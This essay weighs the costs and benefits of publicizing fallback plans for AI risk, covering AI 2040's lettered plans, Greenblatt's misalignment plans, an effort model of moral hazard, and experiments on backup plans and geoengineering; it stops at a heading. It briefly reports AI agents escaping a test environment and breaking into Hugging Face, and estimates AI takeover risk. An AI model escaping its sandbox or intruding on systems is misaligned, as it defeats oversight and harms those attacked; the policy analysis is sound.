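# The costs and benefits of publicizing fallback plans for AI risk

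## What a fallback plan is and who hears about it

Advanced artificial intelligence may become too capable for people to control, and many researchers, charities and officials now work on preventing that. Their main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that does everything better, faster and more cheaply than the best humans. They usually want governments and companies to adopt a particular plan, often an international agreement to develop AI more slowly. Many also have some idea of what they would do or advise if nobody adopts it.

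People working on AI risk disagree about whether to publicize fallback plans. Publishing a second-best plan might draw effort away from the best one, look to governments like an admission of defeat, give companies an excuse to race each other, or give rivals useful information. It might also let outsiders find the plan's faults while there is time to fix them, and let other people start preparing. This question is central to two recent disputes, over the AI developer Anthropic's dropped promise to pause development and over the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that recommends one course for the world and sketches four others.

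The *first plan* is what people prefer and try to bring about. A *fallback plan* is what they would do, or advise, if the first plan fails or others refuse it. Refusal and failure may call for different fallbacks. If China turns down a treaty to slow AI, the world is roughly where it was before the talks. If China signs and the treaty collapses some years later, the world may have ten or a hundred times more computing power than before, which would make a new race faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare he guessed that ten times the computing power would make AI research three times faster, and a hundred times would make it ten times faster. *AI 2040* therefore has a separate provision for a broken treaty, under which either side can destroy the newer data centres.

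A fallback is useful because ambitious plans depend on many things going right together. *We need breadth first AI safety plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eight conditions behind Google's safety plan of April 2025 and notes that the plan fails if any one of them does. If, for illustration, each condition had a 90% chance of holding and they were independent, all eight would hold about 43% of the time. A fallback that worked in half of the remaining cases would raise the chance of a good outcome to about 72%. This calculation assumes that the 43% doesn't change once other people know about the fallback, which opponents of publicizing deny.

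### Having, preparing and publicizing

People who argue about fallbacks often treat three acts as one. *Having* a fallback means having settled what to do if the first plan fails. *Preparing* it means using money, staff time or goodwill now so that it will work later. *Publicizing* it means making it known outside the group that holds it. A government can have a fallback it never funds, or fund one it keeps secret. People can also publish an option they have done little to prepare. In the comments under the announcement of *AI 2040*, one of the AI Futures Project's writers explained that the short scenarios for some of the alternatives are less detailed than the main one and trail off without a definite outcome.

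A government that hopes to stay ahead in AI without any treaty might still keep one in reserve in case progress becomes frightening. It would then want to have equipment ready that lets two countries check each other's data centres. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo from July 2026, puts the cost of the initial hardware at single-digit billions and the addition to the price of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1 to 1%. Without the devices, Kokotajlo said, the two countries could send people to confirm that the chips were switched off. But the chips would then earn nothing during a crash programme of six to eighteen months to get the checking system working.

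The government pays for the devices whether it announces them or builds them quietly, so the money is a cost of preparing. The cost of publicizing comes from what other people do or believe because they know about the plan. Domestic companies might start lobbying against a treaty they can now see coming, or Beijing might conclude that Washington expects to need one. Staff time is also a cost of preparing. The AI Futures Project spent most of a year's working time on *AI 2040*, and thinking the plan through would have taken that time even if the project had never published it.

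The effects of publicizing a fallback are the differences between a world where outsiders know about it and one where they do not, with the same preparation in both. This comparison is harder to make when the preparation is large, because a government cannot easily hide a factory or a few hundred new inspectors. A few fallbacks cannot be secret at all. The provision for a broken treaty in *AI 2040* relies on both the United States and China being able to use kill switches in new data centres, so neither government could hide the arrangement from the other.

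### The audiences

A published fallback plan reaches at least four audiences. Supporters may put less effort into the first plan once they know there is a backup. Governments may take the fallback as a sign that the planners no longer expect the first plan to succeed. Rival developers and rival states may treat it as permission to race, or use it to learn what the other side will do and where that side is weak. The public, including outside experts, can find mistakes in the fallback and begin preparing for it.

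Authors tend to write for one of these audiences, but the others read the text too. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2040* discusses a race with China at such length because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms. One early reviewer criticized this choice. Authors can also publish material less prominently. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the team moved its material on the far future from the main text to a supplement. They feared that policymakers would balk at a discussion of which kind of auction should distribute galaxies. A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* still wondered whom such documents are for.

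Most people hear a much shorter version of a plan than the published document. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz expected that most people who interact with the scenario would never read it, and he listed the five points likely to reach them: slow AI down, make a deal with China, monitor computing power, threaten to destroy it if the deal breaks, and expect very fast change anyway. None of the four alternative plans is on his list. Such plans are public, in that any analyst in a rival's government can look them up, but almost no voters have heard of them. A fallback plan therefore probably needs little publicity to inform rivals or draw criticism from experts, because both depend on people who read closely. It needs much more to affect voters, or a minister who reads only the news summary.

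### Two published lists

Much of the debate refers to two lists of lettered plans. The older one is in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It orders five situations by political will, meaning how much cost and delay governments, companies and voters will accept to reduce AI risk. As political will falls, so does lead time, which is roughly how long those in front can spend on safety. An AI-generated abstract of the post gives the risk of a takeover by AI systems as 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

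The other list is in *AI 2040*. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered its release on 9 July and quoted its central recommendation, an international deal between all major world powers to avoid a race to superintelligence. *AI 2040*'s six named authors are Greenblatt, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo. The letters in the two lists look alike but have different meanings.

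| Letter | Greenblatt, October 2025 | *AI 2040*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation gives ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled rise in AI capability | The US and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 |
| B | The US government secures one to three years for safety work | The US slows a little and also fights to hold China's AI back |
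| C | The leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety, then hands the work over to AI quickly | The US "burns the lead": it slows a little, but stays ahead of China |
| D | A small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power | The companies race as fast as they can |
| E | Hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort, so the task is to build political will | No such plan |
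| S | No such plan | Governments shut AI development down |

*AI 2040* sets out options for an American president who takes office in 2029, after an election fought largely over AI. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 by default. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the options are ordered by speed, from Plan D, the fastest, to Plan S, the slowest. Plan C allows a delay of only a few months, because he estimates that the United States leads China by about six months. Plan B covers hostile measures ranging from strict export controls to cyber sabotage and military strikes. He also mentioned an option that isn't on the list, in which the United States slows down on its own and hopes that China follows. He now thinks that serious domestic regulation should come before the deal with China.

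The people who recommend Plan A as their first choice think it will probably not happen. According to 80,000 Hours, they give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance. Kokotajlo changed his own estimates within weeks of publication. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The host of the Lawfare interview, recorded on 3 August, said that after the break-in Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. These estimates are judgements, so a shift of three points should not carry much weight.

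Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if it does, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Greenblatt's 7% was an estimate of a different outcome under a different plan, so the higher figure doesn't mean the newer plan is worse.

More fundamentally, Greenblatt's letters mostly describe how much help is available and what a sensible person would do with it, while the letters in *AI 2040* describe what a government chooses. If a president chose Plan D from *AI 2040* and let the companies race, Greenblatt's Plan D might be about the best that worried employees could manage. This difference also explains how Greenblatt could put his name to both documents, since someone can advocate one plan and do most of their practical work on another. According to his post's abstract, he concluded from the probabilities and risks together that people should direct most of their effort at his Plans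 C and D, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Nine months later he co-wrote a case for an international deal. In a comment on its release, which Mowshowitz reprints, he said that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it seemed worthwhile.

### One group's fallback is another's first plan

The AI Futures Project's Plans B, C, D and S mostly describe what a government might do, rather than what the project itself would advise if its preferred plan failed. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plans B, C and D each come in two versions. The government either starts with the plan or turns to it after negotiations fail. The resulting policy could be the same in both versions, but it is a fallback only in the second. In the short scenarios for these three plans, the talks fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance.

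Plan S is the clearest example of a plan that is a first choice for some people and a fallback for others. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, prefers a shutdown. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people working on safety together with AI systems are likely to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He still sees some use in trying it, since the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, though in a reply to a critic in the comments under its announcement, it called Plan S "a serious proposal" that might even be better.

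Supporters of Plan A and Plan S disagree partly about how hard it is to make AI safe and partly about how long an international agreement would last. Alexander notes in *Introducing Plan A* that the START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades before tensions over Ukraine undid them, while the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. If a shutdown treaty breaks after twenty years with little safety research done, the AI race resumes, so the AI Futures Project wants to do that research in whatever time an agreement provides. People who favour Plan S think this is too pessimistic about what governments can agree on.

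The closest thing the group has to its own fallback is Kokotajlo's account of what would change his mind. He told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to something like Plan S if it proved more feasible and stable, for instance because agreements could last for decades. If a ten-year slowdown would mean simply trusting the Chinese Communist Party not to cheat, he would want something faster than Plan A. Which fallback applies therefore depends on how governments behave.

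Governments that read *AI 2040* start from a different default plan. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan D is basically what the AI companies had, until recently, said they would do. For a government content with that course, a treaty with China is the fallback, to be used once racing has visibly gone wrong. Alexander writes that the AI Futures Project released the plan with this in mind, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready.

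## The moral hazard argument, step by step

People who oppose publicizing fallback plans often fear that supporters of the first plan will work less hard for it. Economists call this kind of problem *moral hazard*, which means taking less care because something or somebody else will absorb part of the loss from failure.

### From fire insurance to seat belts

The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance, where it was common by the late nineteenth century. McCaffrey (2016), in *The morals of moral hazard*, explains that insurers applied it to people as well as situations, often to suggest that a policyholder was dishonest. The economist Kenneth Arrow took it up in a 1963 paper on medical care. He argued that policyholders would ideally have no influence over the event they insure against, but in practice they usually have some. A house fire may be mostly bad luck, but careless owners have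 more fires. Arrow didn't think this weakened the case for much wider insurance.

Mark Pauly answered Arrow in 1968 with a short comment. *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a brief history from the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute (Penn LDI), counts it among the most influential articles in the field. An insured patient who asks for extra treatment pays little of the cost, because the insurer spreads it over everyone else with the same policy. Pauly called this a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". He concluded that complete insurance is not always best, even when everyone dislikes risk, and Arrow agreed in print.

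Pauly's patients are already ill when they ask for more treatment, and economists call this behaviour *ex post* moral hazard. Taking less care to prevent the loss is *ex ante* moral hazard, and *The morals of moral hazard* gives fire insurance as the standard example. The worry about AI plans is about ex ante moral hazard, so some of the best-known evidence on health insurance has little bearing on it. The economist Amy Finkelstein, quoted in Econlib (2015), concluded that Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes, raises annual medical spending by about 25%. That is a large change in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether insured people take worse care of their health.

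In *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*, Arnott and Stiglitz define moral hazard as occurring whenever insurance, "be it explicit or implicit", affects the probability of the event it covers. This definition is broad enough to include fallback plans, which are implicit insurance because they reduce the loss if the first plan fails.

*Risk compensation*, which is closely related to moral hazard but doesn't require an insurer, occurs when people take more risks because a safety device has made each risk less dangerous. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the US government required carmakers in the mid to late 1960s to fit safety features such as seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and padded instrument panels. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found signs that drivers then took more risks. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman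 Thinks You Should Belt* (2016), he recalled that his research assistant had estimated what the death rate would have been without seat belts, compared it with the actual rate, and found no benefit. According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman believed that extra deaths outside the cars had cancelled out the lives saved inside them. If so, the regulations benefited drivers but harmed pedestrians.

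Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the direct benefit of the safety devices was much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* notes that most tests find some offsetting behaviour, but they rely on aggregate figures, which make it hard to see what individual drivers did. Riskier driving probably cancelled some of the added safety, but most of it remained.

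The effect also depends on drivers knowing about the device. Everybody notices a seat belt, but a driver who has never heard of an energy-absorbing steering column has no reason to drive differently because of it. Likewise, a secret fallback plan gives people who don't know about it no reason to act differently, but a published one might.

### The four premises

Applied to AI plans, the argument runs as follows:

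1. Supporters of the first plan learn that a fallback exists.
2. They believe it would work, at least in part.
3. They therefore expect to lose less if the first plan fails.
4. Because they expect to lose less, they work less on the first plan.

"Supporters" here includes donors, campaigners, officials and anyone else whose work makes the first plan more likely.

Many of these people will never learn of the fallback. The researchers and officials who read such documents closely have usually already wondered what happens if a treaty fails, so they may not learn much from reading about it. But a few donors and legislative aides could account for a large share of the work on a treaty, so publication might matter even if few people read the plan.

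Supporters who do hear of a fallback may not believe in it, particularly if its authors don't. The AI Futures Project calls even its preferred course "the least bad plan we currently know of". Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario, reports estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors. Lifland put the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) at 72% under Plan A, 50% under Plan B, 40% under Plan C and 25% under Plan D. He and his co-authors call Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". Anyone who takes these ratings seriously has little reason to relax, but a reader could easily remember that a backup exists and forget how badly its authors rated it.

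Deciding whether to publish a backup plan is harder for an author who thinks it is promising. Seth Herd, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), wrote up two technical methods that he thought promising. They seemed to add so little burden that most developers might adopt them voluntarily, which would make agreements between developers less necessary. He hesitated to publish because, he admitted, promising but untested plans are "an excuse for capabilities to progress at full speed ahead". He went ahead because he wanted other people to look for flaws and thought it important to be honest with the community he was trying to cooperate with. He put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 50% even if the methods were as good as they looked.

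Herd's remark applies to companies looking for an excuse to go faster as well as to complacent supporters. Such a company can point to the methods without believing they work, and the damage then comes from making racing look legitimate rather than from moral hazard.

A fallback can also work without protecting what a particular supporter of a treaty cares about. Hamamoto reports that *AI 2040* sees a high risk of war in Plan B. If the treaty failed, having Plan B available would reduce the loss for someone who mainly wanted to prevent an AI takeover, but someone who mainly wanted to keep the peace might lose just as much. Officials who never expected a catastrophe see no loss to insure against, so a fallback gives them no new reason to ease off.

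Economic theory doesn't guarantee that people who expect to lose less from a failure will work less to prevent it. *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* (1988) shows that even in a simple model of insurance, effort can jump as the terms of the policy change, and may not always move in the same direction. Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) also point out that moral hazard makes markets inefficient only when nobody can observe what people do to prevent accidents. A foundation can check that a campaign group is still spending its grant on the treaty, but it is much harder to check whether a senator is still trying.

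### A model of effort

A small model shows when working less is a mistake. Let *e* be the chance that the first plan succeeds, and suppose that supporters determine it by how hard they work. Reaching a chance of *e* costs them 62.5*e*², so each extra percentage point costs more than the last. If the first plan fails, the loss is 100, of which the fallback recovers a share *r*. Supporters choose *e* to minimise

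total cost = 62.5*e*² + 100(1 − *r*)(1 − *e*)

where 62.5*e*² is the cost of effort and the rest is the expected harm. Raising *e* slightly adds to the cost of effort at a rate of 125*e* and reduces the harm at a rate of 100(1 − *r*). The best choice is where these are equal, which is *e* = 0.8(1 − *r*).

| Situation | Chance that the first plan succeeds | Cost of effort | Expected harm | Total cost |
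|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no fallback | 80% | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| The fallback recovers 30% of the loss, and supporters know | 56% | 19.6 | 30.8 | 50.4 |
| The fallback recovers 30%, but supporters haven't heard of it | 80% | 40 | 14 | 54 |
| Supporters expect the fallback to recover 30%, but it recovers nothing | 56% | 19.6 | 44 | 63.6 |
| The fallback recovers 75%, and supporters know | 20% | 2.5 | 20 | 22.5 |

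The 30% figure is plausible. Suppose that without a fallback, the world ends up in *AI 2040*'s Plan D. By Lifland's estimates, losing Plan A would then cut the chance of avoiding a takeover from 72% to 25%, a drop of 47 points. Having Plan C ready would recover 15 of those points, or about 32% of the loss. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, so this is only a rough guide.

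When supporters know about a fallback that would recover 30% of the loss, they let the first plan's chance of success fall from 80% to 56%, and expected harm rises from 20 to 30.8. Expected harm is highest when the fallback recovers 37.5% of the loss, and it returns to 20 only when the fallback recovers 75%. A known fallback that recovers less than 75% therefore leaves expected harm higher than having no fallback.

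Yet the total of effort and harm falls from 60 to 50.4, because supporters save more in effort than they lose in extra harm. If they bear the whole loss themselves and judge the fallback correctly, working less on the first plan is the right decision. In October 2025, Greenblatt advised directing most effort at his Plans C and D, which is a deliberate shift of this kind. Whether it is a good one depends on his estimates of how likely and how dangerous each situation is.

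Overrating the fallback is a mistake. If supporters expect it to recover 30% and it recovers nothing, expected harm rises from 20 to 44 and the total cost rises to 63.6. The increase in total cost grows with the square of the error, so expecting a worthless fallback to recover 60% would add 14.4, four times the 3.6 added by expecting 30%.

Working less also does damage when other people bear the harm, as pedestrians did in Peltzman's study. Suppose the people who decide how much effort to make bear only half the loss, perhaps because they run a company or govern one country out of many. With no fallback, they aim for a 40% chance of success, and the total cost to everyone is 70. If they know about a fallback that would recover 30% of the loss, they aim for only 28%. The total cost still falls, to 55.3, but it would fall further, to 52, if they didn't know about the fallback.

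### What publicity adds

Even a secret fallback can make the people who wrote it complacent. Publicity changes what other people believe. In the model, the effect of publicity is the difference between a fallback that supporters know about and an equally good one that they don't.

When supporters bear the whole loss, publicity raises expected harm from 14 to 30.8 but lowers the total cost from 54 to 50.4. Under secrecy, they work harder than they would choose to if they knew the facts. When they bear only half the loss, publicity raises the total cost from 52 to 55.3. The fallback is worth having in both cases, and the case for secrecy is strongest when the harm from supporters' reduced effort would fall on other people.

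Publicity can also correct overoptimism. Some people assume, without having seen any plan, that governments or AI companies would cope if a treaty failed. If they expect this to prevent 30% of the loss when it would actually prevent none, a published fallback with an honest rating could persuade them to work harder. In the model, expected harm would then drop from 44 back to 20. The effect of publicity on effort therefore depends on what readers believed beforehand.

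The added harm also depends on the first plan's chance of success. If *a* is that chance with no fallback, publicity raises expected harm by 100*a* × *r*(1 − *r*). With *a* at 80% and *r* at 30%, that is 16.8. But Hamamoto reports that five of *AI 2040*'s authors put the chance of Plan A happening at only 3 to 15%, slightly below the range that 80,000 Hours gave for Plan A or something like it. If effort were so difficult that supporters would aim for only a 10% chance with no fallback, publicity would add 2.1 to the expected harm. Moral hazard is therefore a weaker objection to publishing a backup when the first plan is unlikely to succeed.

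### What the model leaves out

The model treats supporters as one person with one budget. In reality, thousands of people contribute, and few of them can change the outcome much alone. Those who work on a treaty for a salary, or because they think it is right, may not adjust their effort to the expected loss at all.

The model also measures effort and catastrophe on the same scale, which many people who worry about extinction would reject. They would count only the expected harm, not the effort saved. But stakes that high also make supporters less likely to reduce their effort. If the loss from failure were 1,000 rather than 100, they would make the maximum effort whether the fallback recovered none of it or 80%. This suggests that a published fallback is more likely to affect lukewarm supporters than committed ones.

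In the model, *r* is fixed, and supporters who withdraw effort from the first plan don't spend it on anything else. In practice they might spend it on preparing the fallback, which would raise *r*. Some work also serves both plans. Equipment for checking data centres, for example, would be useful for a treaty now and for one that governments turn to later.

Finally, a fallback can increase effort. A plan for what to do after failure has to describe the failure, which can make the danger more vivid. In *AI 2040*'s version of Plan B, as Hamamoto summarises it, cyberattacks give way to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the American president is under pressure either to hand control to AI systems or to escalate towards war. This could well make readers more eager for a treaty.

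A fallback can also relieve despair. In the model, supporters always believe that more work improves the odds, but someone who thinks a treaty is nearly impossible, and that everything is lost without one, may give up. A second plan that might still prevent some of the harm gives that person a reason to stay involved, and some of their work may go to the treaty. The model can't show whether this effect outweighs the complacency, though experiments on backup plans and on solar geoengineering provide some evidence.

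## Evidence on whether backup plans reduce effort

The effort model assumes that people work less once they know a fallback would absorb part of the loss. Psychologists and economists have run experiments that bear on this assumption. In some, participants made their own backup plan, which shows the effect of having one. In others, participants learned about a plan that somebody else had made, which is much closer to publicizing a fallback. Most of the evidence that backup plans reduce effort comes from experiments in which people made their own.

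### Backup plans in the laboratory

Shin and Milkman (2016), in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, tested whether merely thinking about a backup plan makes people do worse at their original goal. They define a backup plan as a plan to switch, if the first goal proves out of reach, to a different goal that serves the same larger purpose. One of their examples is a doctoral student who wants a university job and would apply to Google if she couldn't get one. Applying to a second kind of university department wouldn't count, because that is another route to the same goal. Earlier researchers had found that extra routes to a goal make people more committed to it, apparently because it then looks easier to reach.

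In all four of their experiments, participants unscrambled sentences and earned a reward if they did well. The backup group first had to think of other ways to get what the reward would give them, while the control group went straight to the task.

| Participants | Reward | What the backup group thought about | Sentences unscrambled, backup group | Sentences unscrambled, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
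| 160 people at a Midwestern university | An energy bar | Other ways to find free food on campus | 4.21 | 4.48 |
| 119 online workers | Permission to skip a five-minute study | Other ways to save five minutes | 6.67 | 7.23 |
| 368 online workers | Permission to skip a five-minute study | Other ways to save five minutes | 6.80 | 7.14 |
| 134 people at a Northeastern university | One dollar | Other ways to save a dollar | 2.38 | 3.32 |

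The backup group did worse in every experiment, by 5 to 8% in the first three and by 28% in the last. The gaps were about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small to medium. Several of the results only just passed the conventional threshold for statistical significance, so a replication by another team would be very useful.

Shin and Milkman added extra groups to rule out other explanations. In the second experiment, participants who were told about easy ways to save five minutes, but weren't asked to plan anything, unscrambled an average of 7.18 sentences, almost the same as the control group. In the third experiment, participants who listed what they might do with five spare minutes unscrambled an average of 7.12. The drop therefore doesn't seem to come from learning that the reward is easy to replace, or from being tired after thinking.

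Shin and Milkman's explanation is that a backup plan makes failure less painful to imagine, so people want success less. The experiments are weaker evidence for this explanation than for the finding that people with backup plans did worse. After the last experiment, participants rated how much they had wanted the dollar, and the backup group's ratings were 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale. Shin and Milkman estimated that weaker desire accounted for 0.24 of the backup group's 0.94-sentence shortfall, or about a quarter, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.58. But participants who had just done badly may have told themselves that they never much wanted the dollar. In the first experiment, the two groups gave similar ratings of how important and valuable the snack was.

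The result should hold only where effort matters. Shin and Milkman don't expect a backup plan to hurt when luck or innate skill decides the outcome, since wanting to win less doesn't change a person's luck. They think a backup plan might help in such cases by giving people a more realistic view of the odds. The prospects of an AI treaty depend partly on events that campaigners don't control, such as an election or the July break-in at Hugging Face. But drafting the treaty and persuading officials to read it do depend on effort.

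The participants who heard about easy ways to save five minutes are the most relevant to publicity, because they received somebody else's list of alternatives, as readers of a published fallback do. They worked about as hard as people who received nothing. Shin and Milkman point this out in a footnote but caution that it isn't an exact test. They also suspect that a backup plan does less harm if it is much less attractive than the original goal, or if people are already sure how much they want that goal.

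Scientific American's *Having a "Plan B" Can Hurt Your Chances of Success* suggests that organisations might keep work on a backup plan secret. The footnote gives this advice little support. If thinking up the plan is what reduces effort, the loss comes from having a fallback rather than from publicizing it, and falls mainly on the people who write the plan, even if they never show it to anyone.

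Napolitano and Freund, psychologists at the University of Zurich, have a more mixed view of backup plans. In *On the Use and Usefulness of Backup Plans* (2016), they argue that some backups act as a safety net that supports the first plan, while others use resources needlessly and weaken it. They say the effect depends on a backup's *complexity value*, meaning the added benefits and drawbacks of having it compared with pursuing the same goal by a single strategy. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Backup Plans Backfire*, they think people are often poor at estimating the drawbacks, which include the time a backup takes to develop. The benefits can include the confidence to commit to the original goal at all.

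In later work, Napolitano and Freund tested what they call the backup plan paradox, the idea that investing in a backup may help cause the failure it is meant for. In one of their five studies, 160 participants prepared a crib sheet, and those who felt they had put more into it were more likely to use it. Napolitano and Freund describe their support for the paradox as "primarily correlative". People who expect to fail have good reason to put more work into a crib sheet, so the expectation of failure could explain the result. Shin and Milkman's survey of 120 people at a train station has the same problem. Nearly half had a backup plan for some goal, and those people reported making less effort towards that goal, but they may have made the backup because they already cared less or doubted that they would succeed.

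### The dispute over solar geoengineering

A free snack is very different from a treaty on AI. Solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, is a closer comparison because it is a fallback for a danger that threatens everybody. The first plan is to cut emissions. The best-known geoengineering proposal is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft or other equipment would release reflective particles high in the atmosphere. The particles would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming.

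In 2006 Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay calling for research on aerosol injection because governments were doing so little about emissions. Some scientists thought he shouldn't have raised the subject in public. Mark Lawrence, another atmospheric scientist, discussed their objection in a commentary subtitled "To speak or not to speak".

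*Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) lists four concerns that had limited research on geoengineering. One was that people might see geoengineering as a substitute for cutting emissions, which could "undercut human resolve to deal with the cause of the original problem". The report treats this concern as central, but concludes that the relationship between research and emission cuts is too complicated to say whether encouraging one would discourage the other. People on both sides of that question were guessing how others would behave, much as people who argue about AI fallbacks do now.

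### What people do when they hear about a fallback

Nine years after Crutzen's essay, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015) reported what they described as the first experiment on actual behaviour, in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*. They gave each of 658 Germans €10. Participants could keep the money or spend some of it on carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. Each €1 offset covered 50 kg of carbon dioxide. Everyone first read a text about climate change. One group also read about aerosol injection, including its risks and benefits, and another read an equally long text with more information about climate change.

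People who had read about aerosol injection bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.00 for those who read only the basic text and 4.22 for those who read the longer climate text. These differences were not statistically significant. After adjusting for characteristics such as education and a sense of moral duty, Merk and colleagues estimated that reading about the technology raised purchases by about 0.8 offsets, which was significant. But participants answered several of the questions used in this adjustment, including the one about moral duty, after reading the texts. If the texts changed their answers, the adjustment could distort the comparison. The evidence that a fallback makes people do more is therefore weaker than the evidence that it doesn't make them do less.

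Merk and colleagues also asked participants whether they thought aerosol injection would work. Contrary to the moral hazard argument, those who thought it would work didn't buy fewer offsets. The increase in purchases appeared among people who thought it would be largely ineffective or who couldn't judge. In the group that read about the technology, 42% said it had made them more alarmed about climate change and 3% less alarmed, but people whose level of alarm hadn't changed also bought more offsets. Merk and colleagues concluded that participants saw the technology itself as a threat and wanted to make its use less likely.

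Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, ran a larger test with 2,284 Americans and concealed its topic from them. Each participant read short texts on abortion and gene editing, and a third on either solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Participants then decided whether to donate up to 30 pence of their earnings to charity and whether to click on links to real petitions.

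| Third text | Gave to a climate charity | Clicked on a climate petition | Support for a carbon tax, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | 15.4% | 15.3% | 3.71 |
| Ordinary emission cuts | 14.3% | 16.2% | 3.81 |
| Racism | 14.8% | 15.8% | 3.80 |

None of the differences between the geoengineering group and the others was significant. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo ruled out a change of five percentage points or more in the share of people donating. But only about 15% of participants donated to the climate charity, so a drop of three points, which the data could not rule out, would have removed a fifth of the donors.

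Other results conflict. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite an American experiment in which reading about geoengineering reduced support for emission cuts, by an amount that depended on how the text described the technology. They cite another in which it increased support for a carbon tax. Differences in wording could explain some of this conflict. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner report a Facebook experiment with about 340,000 people in which they found an effect only when they used extreme messengers and framings. Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine (*Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action*, 2024) that exaggerated messages could produce either moral hazard or its opposite, but sensible descriptions produced neither.

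### Fallbacks that other people might use

Unlike a person deciding whether to buy an offset, governments have to think about what others will do, and a few laboratory games have tried to capture this. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, put 120 students into groups of three and gave each student 100 tokens per round. To represent cutting emissions, students could spend tokens on protecting the whole group from a coming loss. In some sessions, from the sixth round on, any player could use a free technology after this spending to prevent part of the remaining loss. The highest level of the technology that anyone chose applied to the whole group, and players differed in how much of it they wanted.

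Before geoengineering became available in one set of sessions, players in both sets spent about 48 tokens each on protection. Over the next ten rounds, players with geoengineering spent an average of 41 tokens, while players without it spent 32.6. Those with geoengineering probably spent more because they feared each other. Whoever wanted the most geoengineering usually got it, and groups ended up with about 25% more than was best for them. Spending more on protection at the start reduced the need for geoengineering, and therefore the damage that a player who wanted too much of it could do.

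A follow-up, *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023), varied how likely the fallback was to work. The experiment put 104 people into groups of four, and each group had 200 tokens in total. Each token spent on protection saved 1% of everybody's remaining tokens, so 100 tokens gave full protection. If a group fell short, any member could deploy a technology that would either save everything the group had left or destroy it all. Players knew the odds from the start.

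| Chance that the technology works | Average spending on protection, per group | Groups reaching full protection | Players who chose to deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technology available | 77.9 | 7.7% | Not applicable |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8.3% | 79.5% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36.1% | 15.3% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33.3% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 95.0 | 38.9% | 6.8% |

When the technology had at most a 50% chance of working, groups spent more on protection than groups with no technology, and about a third of them protected themselves completely. When it was 90% reliable, they spent 16% less. That drop was not statistically significant, but each figure for the technology comes from only 36 groups. The game could easily have missed a real effect, so a reliable fallback may well reduce effort.

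Spending less on protection would also have been sensible in this game. A group that bought full protection kept 100 of its 200 tokens. If everybody had spent nothing and someone had deployed the 90% technology, the group would have kept 180 on average. Players reduced their spending much less than these payoffs would have justified, which suggests that people don't adjust their effort to a fallback as smoothly as the effort model assumes.

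### Expecting moral hazard in others

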